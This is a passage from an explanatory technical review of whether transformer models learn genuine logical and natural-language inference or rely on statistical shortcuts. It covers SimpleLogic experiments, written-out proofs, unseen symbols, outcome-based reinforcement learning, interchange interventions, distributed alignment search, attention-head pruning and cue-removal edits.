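After the copying step, a true condition has a value of at least 0.8 and any other condition has a value of at most 0.2. If all three conditions are true, the sum of their values, s, is at least 2.4 and the conclusion gets the value 1. If at least one is not true, s is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the conclusion gets 0.

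### The same problems sampled in two ways

To see whether BERT would learn such a procedure, Zhang and colleagues generated training problems with two methods. "Rule-priority" picks facts and rules at random, then uses forward chaining to determine whether the query is true. "Label-priority" first decides at random which adjectives are true, then picks facts and rules that agree with those choices. They say either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. They generated 560,000 problems with each method, divided equally among depths of zero to six steps, and trained one BERT model on each set.

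| Training | Test | 0 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 66.9% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 69.2% |

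On six-step problems, the models scored 95.5% and 99.0% when the test problems came from the same method as the training problems, but 57.3% and 69.2% when they came from the other method.

Training on both kinds of problem didn't solve this. The resulting model scored 95.6% on six-step problems from the mixture. Zhang and colleagues then changed the label-priority method slightly, so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs, and the model's accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

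### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a problem can make more statements provable, but never fewer. Problems with more rules are therefore more likely to have a true query, unless someone designs the data to prevent it. Among the rule-priority problems, the query was true in 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues call such a cue a statistical feature. The number of facts is another, for the same reason, and so is the average number of adjectives per statement, because rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy. The strength of these correlations depends on the sampling method, so a model that relies on them makes mistakes when the method changes.

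To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rule-priority data. For each number of rules up to 80, half of the queries were true. The table shows accuracy on six-step problems.

| Training | Rule-priority | Balanced rule-priority | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rule-priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

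The first model did 7.2 points worse on the balanced problems, and Zhang and colleagues say that only its use of the number of rules can explain this. But the second model also did 2.6 points worse on them, although that cue was of little use in its training data. The balanced problems may simply be harder, in which case the cue accounts for only part of the first model's drop. The first model still got 88.3% of the balanced problems right, so it must have relied mostly on something else. The gain on label-priority problems, from 57.3% to 68.1%, is better evidence that the cue had interfered with learning.

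Removing several features at once quickly increases the number of problems that must be generated. Among the rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and about 2.7 adjectives per statement, only 0.9% have a false query. A balanced set needs 50%, so Zhang and colleagues would have to generate about 56 times as many problems (0.5 / 0.009) and discard most of them. This is one reason they consider it infeasible to remove all such features.

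Their method takes so much computation because it generates problems and throws most of them away. Asking one true and one false question about the same facts and rules would take less. Clark and colleagues asked equal numbers of true and false questions about each of their lists, so a model could not infer the answer from the number of rules alone. It could still use features that involve the query, such as how many rules have the queried adjective as their conclusion. Researchers could balance those features too, but they could not balance every feature, because the complete problem determines the answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky similarly argued that balancing everything in ordinary text would leave nothing to learn.

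### No reasoning or imperfect reasoning?

The hand-set weights show that BERT had enough capacity to solve the problems, and any problem could have appeared in the training data. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, explain why such coverage isn't enough. Suppose a model sees random pairs of 50-digit binary numbers and has to learn when to answer "yes". The rule could be "the first number is larger" or "the first number is at least as large". These rules differ only when the numbers are equal, about once in 10¹⁵ pairs. A model that learned the wrong rule would score practically 100% on random pairs and 0% on equal ones.

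Training can even move a model away from a correct solution. György and colleagues report a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, who co-wrote the SimpleLogic study. He started with weights that solved a logic task exactly and found that further training on examples of the task could make the model inexact. György and colleagues attribute this to the usual training loss, which moves the weights towards a solution that separates the training examples by a wide margin, even if that solution is not exact.

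Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. Their results show that it had not learned the complete procedure, but the two models failed in different ways. The rule-priority model scored at least 99.3% on label-priority problems of up to two steps, then did steadily worse as the problems got longer. A model that performed a few steps correctly and relied on cues for longer problems would produce this pattern, so "imperfect reasoning" is a fair description.

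The label-priority model probably learned very little of the procedure beyond looking up stated facts. It scored 99.9% on two-step problems generated by the same method as its training data, but only 53.0% on those generated by the other method. It then did better on six-step problems than on two-step ones, whereas occasional mistakes in carrying out the steps would have lowered its score on longer problems.

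### Writing out the steps

The BERT models had to answer each problem in a single pass through their layers, and their training examples gave only the final answer. György and colleagues trained a newer kind of transformer, which generates text one word at a time as chatbots do, to write out the forward chaining before answering. For the problem about Alice, the model would list the facts "kind" and "tall", quote the rule "If kind, then calm", add "calm" as a new fact, list all three facts, and continue this way until it reached "proud".

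They trained this model on rule-priority problems and tested it on 2,048 problems from each method. It scored 100% on rule-priority problems and 99.9% on label-priority ones. The same architecture did much worse on both when it had to answer directly.

When a model writes out the steps, each prediction only requires finding a rule whose conditions are on the current list and copying its conclusion. The model can read earlier conclusions from its own text instead of working them all out within its layers, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps in the same way. Training also corrects every step. A model that has learned only that problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true" can often guess the final answer, but it can't predict which fact comes next.

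This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn a procedure that works across sampling methods, but the experiment differed from the BERT one. The problems were smaller, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules, and the model kept receiving new ones. A model with an error rate of about 0.15% could also get a perfect score on 2,048 problems, and György and colleagues stress that the model was still not exact.

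Written proofs don't always prevent shortcuts either. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) repeated the BERT experiment and found the same kind of failure, then trained two versions of the language model BART on problems with proofs. WP-BART, which wrote the whole proof at once, still appeared to use the number of rules as a shortcut. SIP-BART, which wrote one step at a time and used a separate proof-checking program, largely avoided such cues and was clearly more accurate than BERT, though it too failed on some problems. György and colleagues' model also wrote a whole proof but did much better, possibly because it relisted all the current facts before each step.

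### Unfamiliar symbols

Forward chaining works with any symbols, so a model that has learned the general procedure should handle symbols it has never seen. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out their steps on similar problems and held back 100 symbols for testing. The models did well with familiar symbols, but a standard transformer failed even when only the query was new. It often ignored the new symbol or wrote a familiar one in its place.

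One reason is that training teaches a model never to produce symbols that are absent from the data. Another is that the vectors representing those symbols become almost identical. Lazić and colleagues proved that this can happen under ordinary gradient descent. If W_i and W_j are the vectors of two unseen symbols, then after each training step

new distance between W_i and W_j ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × old distance

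Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of a standard penalty on large weights, r is a limit on the size of the vectors that the last layer receives, and p is the highest probability the model gives either symbol on any training example. As the model learns that the symbols never occur, p approaches zero. Once r²p is smaller than λ, the distance shrinks with every step. A model that can hardly tell U1 from U2 can't reliably apply "If U1, then U2".

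Three changes helped: adding a shortcut for copying symbols from the input, training on a wider variety of symbols, and either keeping the symbols' vectors fixed or resetting them every 100 steps. With fixed vectors and enough variety, the models could solve problems made up entirely of new symbols. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the models represented and copied symbols, rather than from an inability to learn the deduction.

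Google's Gemma 3 models show a milder form of the problem. They have 99 symbols reserved for later use. In the smallest model, the vectors of these symbols had an average similarity of 0.78, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average for ordinary symbols was 0.09. When fine-tuned on logic problems, this model took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the reserved symbols, but fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters. However, completely new symbols are rare in practice because models usually break unfamiliar words into familiar pieces.

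### Rewarding only the final answer

György's and Lazić's models learned from correct written steps. Reinforcement learning can instead reward a model only for its final answer. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved that this can teach a model to reason step by step, but only with suitable training problems.

The task's input describes two separate chains of n points and names a starting point on one of them. The model has to find the end of that chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this in a single step for chains of every length. A one-layer transformer can do it by moving along the chain one point at a time and writing down each point. It could also earn the reward by moving back and forth along the correct chain until it reached the end, because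 the reward depends only on the final answer.

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved two results about what training does:

- If a fixed share of the problems start within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns to move forward at each step. The training time grows only polynomially with n, and the learned behaviour also works from starting points farther away. (The proof also assumes that the remaining problems are sufficiently hard, which may not be necessary.)
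- If every problem starts at least a certain fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour remains almost unchanged even after training for a time that grows exponentially with n.

The untrained model moves partly at random and sometimes jumps to the other chain. On a long problem, it is about equally likely to finish at either end regardless of its first move, so the reward provides almost no information about which moves were good. When the end is one step away, a forward move earns the reward immediately.

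The proofs cover a very simple transformer that already has a slight preference for moving forward. Experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, suggest that the result applies more widely. The task was to calculate a variable from a system of equations, and every test problem had difficulty 15. Training only on problems of that difficulty gave 52.9% accuracy, while an equal mix of difficulties 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mix of difficulties 1 to 10, all easier than the test problems, still gave 91.6%. Training only on very simple problems did not work.

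In a version where the relevant variables formed a single chain, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained model as tracing the chain back from the target variable and then calculating the values in order. The reward didn't require this method, so the result is evidence of an inductive bias towards an efficient procedure, at least in a model that can write out its steps.

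Including easy problems in the training data is not enough for a model to learn the correct procedure. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on as many one-step problems as six-step ones, and it still failed to learn forward chaining when it had to answer directly.

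## What happens inside the model

A model's internal computations might show that it follows a valid procedure, which correct answers alone can't do. Researchers can read every number a transformer computes and overwrite those numbers while the model runs. If the model follows a particular procedure, changing the internal state that corresponds to one step should change the answer in the way that procedure implies.

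A simpler method only reads the model's internal vectors. A small classifier, called a probe, learns to predict some property from them, such as which noun is the subject. If it succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it when choosing an answer. For example, BERT's vectors contain information about who did what in a sentence, yet BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI usually predict that a sentence entails the same sentence with its subject and object swapped.

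### How negation reverses entailment

Researchers looking for a procedure inside a model need a kind of inference simple enough to write down. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, chose the effect of "not" on entailment between specific and general words. Flowers are plants, so "The three children are holding flowers" entails "The three children are holding plants". The reverse doesn't hold, because the plants could be ferns. Negation switches the direction, so "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". The second sentence doesn't entail the first, because children who are not holding flowers may still be holding ferns.

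Geiger and colleagues built a dataset, MoNLI, by taking sentences from SNLI and replacing one noun with a more general or more specific one. They used each pair of sentences in both directions, so half the examples are entailment and half are neutral. The dataset has 2,678 examples, 1,202 of them with "not". All the replacement nouns occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain errors.

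BERT fine-tuned on SNLI scored 94.4% on the examples without negation and 2.2% on those with it. It evidently identified which noun was more general but answered as if "not" were absent. SNLI provides little training on this, since only 38 of its examples have a negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, hardly changed the results, but few of those may depend on negation reversing the direction of entailment.

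Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned the model further on negated MoNLI examples and tested it on 200 others with different nouns. Accuracy rose to 90.0%, while accuracy on SNLI barely changed, from 90.8% to 90.5%. BERT had never seen the test nouns under negation, so it couldn't have memorised their labels. But the test is fairly narrow, because "dog" and "building" account for 152 of the 200 examples. The 90.0% may also be slightly too high, because Geiger and colleagues used test accuracy to choose which version of the model to report.

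They consider this result only weak evidence about how BERT gets its answers, which is why they looked inside.

### The INFER procedure and the probes

A procedure that Geiger and colleagues call INFER solves every MoNLI example:

1. Compare the two nouns and store their relation in a variable called *lexrel*. The relation is "forward" if the premise has the more specific noun and "reverse" if it has the more general one.
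2. If the sentences contain "not", return the opposite of *lexrel*. Otherwise, return *lexrel* itself.

"Forward" means entailment and "reverse" means neutral. For the negated pair with "plants" in the premise and "flowers" in the hypothesis, *lexrel* is "reverse". The "not" changes this to "forward", so the answer is entailment.

If BERT works like this, some internal vector should play the role of *lexrel*. Geiger and colleagues considered 36 candidates: the vectors for the premise noun, the hypothesis noun and the marker at the front of the input, in each of the 12 layers. They trained probes to predict *lexrel* and INFER's final answer from each vector. As a control, they trained probes on random labels, since a probe that can learn those may just be memorising examples.

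The probes could predict *lexrel* at 34 of the 36 places and the final answer at 32. At the front marker, the probes found *lexrel* in the third and fourth layers but little sign of the final answer, which would fit a model that works out the relation first and applies the negation later. But because the probes found both kinds of information almost everywhere, they couldn't show which copy the model used, or whether it used any.

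### Swapping one internal state for another

Geiger and colleagues therefore carried out interchange interventions, which replace an internal vector from one input with the corresponding vector from another. Suppose they want to test whether the hypothesis noun's vector in the third layer stores *lexrel*:

1. They run BERT on the negated pair with "plants" in the premise and "flowers" in the hypothesis. *Lexrel* is "reverse", and BERT answers "entailment".
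2. They run BERT on a second pair, with "pugs" in the premise and "dogs" in the hypothesis. *Lexrel* is "forward". They save the third-layer vector for "dogs".
3. They run BERT on the first pair again, but overwrite the third-layer vector for "flowers" with the saved one. The later layers then continue as usual.
4. They compare the new answer with INFER's. Changing *lexrel* to "forward" while keeping "not" makes INFER answer "neutral", so BERT should now do the same.

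If the second pair had the same *lexrel* as the first, the answer should stay the same. This test provides evidence that the model's own later layers use the vector, which a probe can't provide.

Testing every pair of examples at all 36 places would have taken too much computation. After a partial search, Geiger and colleagues chose the place in the example above and ran about 7 million interventions there, one for every pair of examples in MoNLI. They then searched for sets of examples in which every swap gave the answer that INFER predicts. The largest set had 98 examples, and three others had 63, 47 and 37.

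The word "partially" in the title therefore refers to a limited set of inputs. Within the largest set, which covers 3.7% of MoNLI, swapping BERT's vectors between examples has the same effect as swapping the values of *lexrel*. All four sets together cover 9.1%. The largest contains only 13 of the 69 nouns by which Geiger and colleagues group the examples, so the match holds within a small range of meanings. If the third-layer vector held one general code for "more specific than", swaps between unrelated nouns should have worked too.

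The true extent of the match could be larger, because BERT may store the relation in another place, or in different places for different inputs, and the search method doesn't guarantee finding the largest set. But the comparison with chance overstates the result. Geiger and colleagues calculate that if swaps had random effects, the expected number of matching sets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. This calculation treats each swap as an independent coin flip, but examples with related nouns are likely to behave alike, as pairs from one HANS template do.

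### Searching for the right directions

Swapping whole vectors is a crude test, because one vector can hold several kinds of information. Swapping individual neurons is no better if the information is spread across them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two neurons:

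h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. It stores the first input in the combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, which equals x₁, rather than in h₁ alone. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. Replacing h₁ with 0.60, its value when both inputs are 1, doesn't change the answer to "true", because 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54. The answer does become "true" if the combination is changed from 0 to 1 and the state is left unchanged in the perpendicular direction.

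Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. If h_base and h_source are the vectors from the two inputs, the intervention produces

h_new = h_base + BBᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The columns of B are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The formula copies the source's values along these vectors and keeps the base's values along directions perpendicular to them. Training adjusts B, but not the model, so that the model's answers after the swap match the proposed procedure's as often as possible.

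Geiger and colleagues applied this to a BERT model that solved MoNLI perfectly. In the front marker's 768-dimensional vector at the ninth layer, they found 256 directions for the relation between the nouns and another 256 for negation. Swaps along these directions matched the procedure 100% of the time, compared with 56% for the best match from a search over groups of neurons. The 100% is the best of three runs, and they measured it on the same interventions they had used to fit the directions.

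Geiger and colleagues then found that they could split the apparent representation of entailment in those directions into two parts, one for each noun, and that swapping a part still had the predicted effect in 98% of cases. BERT had stored something like "plants" and "flowers" side by side, rather than the abstract relation between them. Later layers might compare the two nouns by a general rule, or they might have learned separate responses for many nouns. The match with INFER is consistent with both possibilities.

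Not all neural networks have this limitation. Geiger and colleagues also trained a small non-transformer network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. Its representation of equality within a pair could not be split into the identities of the two objects, so it had stored the relation itself.

### How flexible an alignment may be

Finding a match between a network and a procedure is little evidence if the search could have matched almost anything. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, researchers can match any network to any procedure if there is no limit on how they translate the network's states into the procedure's variables. The main conditions are that the network solves the task, that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that some state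 of each layer can produce each possible answer. They argue that these usually hold in practice. The idea is that when every input has its own internal state, an unlimited translation can act as a lookup table that sends each swap to a state with the required answer.

They also showed that such translations can be learned. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct name is Juana. A flexible translation aligned a procedure for this task almost perfectly with language models whose weights were still random. Those models couldn't do the task, so the translation must have done most of the computation. The alignment failed when the test sentences used names absent from the translation's training data.

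Researchers had faced the same problem with probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. One response is to allow only linear translations, as distributed alignment search does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, so this restriction is reasonable in practice, but Sutter and colleagues find no principled justification for it.

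Linear translations can mislead as well. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular. Suppose someone adds a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, with no outgoing connections. It can't affect any answer. Now let B be a single direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Between a sentence about a man and one about a woman, the gender value differs by 2 and the number value by 0, and the formula above gives

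BBᵀ(2, 0) = (1, 1)

The swap changes the number value by 1, although the two sentences have the same grammatical number. If that change is enough to turn "is" into "are", gender appears to control the verb. Sutter and colleagues found similar false features in real pretrained models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear translations slightly more flexible than the rotations in the MoNLI study.

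Neither objection applies directly to the 2020 MoNLI study, which swapped whole vectors and fitted no translation, although it did search for the sets on which the swaps worked. The 100% match in the 2023 MoNLI study is more vulnerable because it relies on fitted directions and was not tested on new nouns. A convincing match should hold for words not used in the search and fail for plausible rival procedures. In the 2023 study, a rival procedure that stores only the identity of the premise's noun also matched up to 96% of the time.

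### Negation in newer models

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) applies distributed alignment search with stricter controls to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. It prompts the models rather than fine-tuning them on NLI. A typical item has the premise "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", and the model labels the claim true, false or unknown.

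The proposed procedure has two variables. Let m be 1 if the premise and the claim describe the same event and 0 if they don't. Let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Then

ρ = p_premise × p_claim
answer = m × ρ

A result of +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. In the example, m is 1 and ρ is −1, so the claim is false. If the claim were about PlaceB, m would be 0 and the negation would not matter.

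Doan and colleagues fitted directions for each variable and tested them on held-out events. They also designed contrasts to rule out other explanations, such as the swap copying the source's label, and reported the lowest score among these contrasts. For Qwen, swaps along the directions for m had the predicted effect in 90.7% of cases, and swaps along those for ρ did in 99.9%. When the original claim was unrelated to the premise, changing both variables produced the predicted "true" or "false" in 98.5% and 92.3% of cases, while changing only one almost never did.

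The 99.9% result is weaker evidence for ρ than it seems. When the events match, ρ and the true-or-false answer always coincide, so a swap that only transferred the model's decision would do equally well. In a further test that points to this kind of problem, Doan and colleagues took ρ from a pair with unrelated events and inserted it into a pair with matching events. When both pairs had the same ρ, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did in at most 13.5% of cases. Neither model therefore appears to encode "same polarity" the same way in all contexts, at least along the directions found.

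The directions carried over to new wording. Doan and colleagues fitted them on "did not", but in pairs with matching events the directions also worked at least 98% of the time for forms such as "never" and "failed to". On 620 examples from MNLI, swapping ρ moved the preference between "true" and "false" as predicted in 84% to 95% of cases. Results for event matching were weaker, with swaps that should have turned "unknown" into a definite answer working about 65% of the time.

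Event matching is also the easier half of the procedure in the artificial items, because two sentences describe the same event only if they have the same names and the same verb, which a model can check by comparing words. Comparing words would not be enough in ordinary text, where "bought a car" and "purchased a vehicle" may describe the same event.

### The heuristic core

The studies so far start with a procedure and look for it in a model. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) instead started with BERT's components and asked which ones it needs for MNLI and which for HANS. The smaller BERT has 144 attention heads, 12 in each layer. Each head moves information between positions in the input in its own way, for example from each word to the next.

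Their method, pruning, removes as many components as possible while keeping the model's behaviour:

1. They fine-tune BERT on MNLI and then freeze its weights.
2. They give each head, and each of the other main blocks in the layers, a number between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep). A removed component's output is replaced by its average over the training data.
3. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers so that the remaining subnetwork predicts nearly the same label probabilities as the full model. A penalty pushes it towards a target share of removed components.
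4. They round the numbers to 0 or 1.

Pruning involves some randomness, so Bhaskar and colleagues repeated it with 12 random seeds. With half the components removed, all 12 subnetworks scored within three points of the full model on MNLI. But on non-entailed HANS pairs with an "if" clause, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model.

The subnetworks also differed in which constructions they handled. The one that scored 50.2% on "if" clauses scored 19.5% on swapped subjects and objects, while another scored 18.0% on "if" clauses and 41.4% on swaps. So the variation that McCoy, Min and Linzen found between training runs also exists between parts of a single trained model. With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but got almost all the non-entailed HANS pairs wrong.

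One possible explanation is that BERT contains separate subnetworks, some for heuristics and some for valid rules, which compete during training. Other researchers had proposed this explanation for small networks that first memorise their training data and much later begin to generalise. If this is right, the subnetworks should have few components in common, and the model should need fewer components once the better solution dominates.

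Bhaskar and colleagues found instead that nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that failed on HANS, and that the same nine were already present just before the model began to generalise. They call these heads the heuristic core. Four of the nine mostly connect words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. Others attend to the previous or next word, or to the separator between the sentences.

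They measured how many components BERT needs by finding the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy is within three points of the full model's, and called the size of that subnetwork the model's effective size. Effective size stayed roughly constant during training for MNLI but rose steeply for HANS as accuracy on HANS rose. Some growth is unsurprising, because a small subnetwork can easily match a model that gets nearly everything wrong. Still, the rise counts against the competing explanation, under which the better solution should have needed fewer components.

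### Removing the heuristic heads

If the nine heads only produced heuristic answers, removing them should make BERT better at HANS. The table shows how accuracy changed on four kinds of non-entailed pairs. The first number in a head's label is its layer.

| Removed | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Phrase after the subject | "If" clause | Clause after a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
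| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Head 2.5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| Head 3.7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| Head 4.0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| Head 10.10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 38.7% |
| Heads 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |

Removing head 4.0 lowered accuracy by less than half a point on MNLI but by 41 points on swapped subjects and objects. Without three of the heads, BERT got almost all the swapped pairs wrong. Removing head 10.10, however, improved accuracy on both kinds of clause, so at least one of the nine heads seems to do some harm.

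Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT generalises by adding attention heads that build on the output of the heuristic ones. This makes sense for a pair such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". A model can detect that the roles have changed only after matching "doctor" in one sentence with "doctor" in the other. The overlap heuristic uses only these matches and predicts "entailment" because every word has one. A model that draws the inference also uses them to check whether each person has the same role in both sentences.

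Heuristics and inference are therefore not entirely separate. Word matching can be an early step in a valid procedure or the whole of an invalid one, depending on what the model does after matching the words. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues describe word overlap as necessary for many entailments but not sufficient.

The later steps were incomplete in this BERT model, which rejected 86.7% of the swapped pairs but only a third of the non-entailed clauses. Different subnetworks also succeeded on different constructions. This looks more like a collection of partial rules than a general ability to interpret sentence structure. The results don't establish exactly what the added heads compute, because Bhaskar and colleagues looked for important components rather than a complete procedure.

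The pattern also appears in other models and on another dataset, with some differences. A BERT model trained on QQP had a core of eight heads, five of which also belong to the MNLI core. Removing head 4.0 lowered its accuracy on the non-paraphrases in PAWS from 14.8% to 3.3%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may have learned to match words during pre-training. RoBERTa had a core of 11 heads, but removing any one of them did less damage. In GPT-2, removing some core heads lowered accuracy on "if" clauses by about 13 points, while removing others raised it by up to 10. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with more than 7 billion parameters may generalise differently.

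Strengthening useful attention heads has had only a small effect so far. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) identified heads in Gemma 3 1B that help link a displaced phrase to its place in the sentence, as in "the banker who the tourists saw". Multiplying their output by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%. Those heads may contribute to inference, but the model still does little better than guessing, which gives 50%.

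## Editing out heuristics and training against them

Researchers can also edit the text a model reads. If they remove a cue, such as a negation word, without changing the correct label, a model that doesn't rely on the cue should give the same answer. Or they can change the training so that relying on the cue no longer helps, then see what the model learns instead.

### Edits that change the correct label

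Both ideas build on earlier work in which people edited examples by hand. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to edit SNLI pairs just enough to change their labels. For example, "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". Changing "woman" to "person" in the premise makes the pair neutral. The hypothesis stays the same, so any cue in it that predicted entailment now predicts the wrong label.

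BERT fine-tuned on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on the original pairs and 54.3% on pairs with edited premises. An older network that saw only the hypotheses scored 69.0% and 15.4%. Each hypothesis appears with two edited premises, one for each label it didn't have before. A hypothesis-only model gives both pairs the same answer, so it gets neither right if its original answer was correct and one right if it wasn't. Its expected score on the edited pairs is therefore (100 − 69.0) / 2, or 15.5%, close to the 15.4% it scored. By the same calculation, BERT would have scored 4.8% if it had kept all its original answers, so it must often have changed its answer when the premise was edited.

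Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that a dataset's creators also edit some of its test examples in this way. An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set if it labels every example in it correctly. The editors don't look at any model's answers, so the edits don't target one model's quirks.

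Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. On film reviews, where the edits reversed the correct label, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited reviews, while people scored about 94% on both. BERT labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs. Its error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of pairs with at least one error (22.2%), so it seldom got both versions wrong. In nearly all the pairs it failed, BERT gave the original and edited reviews the same label.

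### How *UNMASK* tests for reliance on a cue

Ravuru and Srivastava reverse this approach in *UNMASK*. Their edits remove a suspected cue and keep the correct label, and language models do the work that people did before. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One such line checks whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations.
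2. After a second model, Qwen3-32B, has checked the code, a program runs each pattern on all 5,000 pairs. It keeps patterns that are linked to a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, then selects the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.
3. A screening test checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong.
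4. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen, which doesn't see the intended label, has to arrive at the same label as before.

Ravuru and Srivastava then compare the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after each edit:

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

They conclude that a classifier uses a pattern if the average drop is statistically significant and larger than three percentage points. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and each model's result was the same in all three training runs. In the table, an odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high when the pattern is present.

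| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Shift for BERT, in points | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all different words | Entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
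| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, but negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT |
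| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

The shifts are moderate. A model that used only word overlap would lose most of its confidence in "entailment" once the overlap was gone, whereas BERT lost 11 to 15 points.

### Why the edits are better evidence than a correlation

Two models trained on the same data can treat a cue differently. BERT and RoBERTa were both trained on MNLI, but three patterns that affected BERT shifted RoBERTa's probabilities by less than three points. The edits reveal this difference, which odds ratios can't show because they describe only the data.

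Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the last pattern in the table, which has the highest odds ratio but failed the test for both models. This example is less convincing because only 27 edited pairs were available, which may have been too few to detect the effect. BERT's average shift was 7.4 points, larger than for two of the patterns that passed the test for BERT.

The conclusions depend on the edits preserving each pair's label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited NLI pairs and found that 45 clearly kept their label. In the other five, the edit softened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". An edit that turns a contradiction into a neutral pair should lower the probability of "contradiction", even in a model that makes perfect inferences. If a tenth of the edits did this completely, the average probability would fall by up to 10 points, more than half of the shifts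 in the table. The real effect is probably much smaller because the five cases were borderline.

The original pairs also came from the classifiers' training data. A model tends to be more confident about pairs it has trained on, so rewriting one may lower its confidence regardless of what the edit removes. Testing edits of a similar size that leave the pattern in place would measure this effect.

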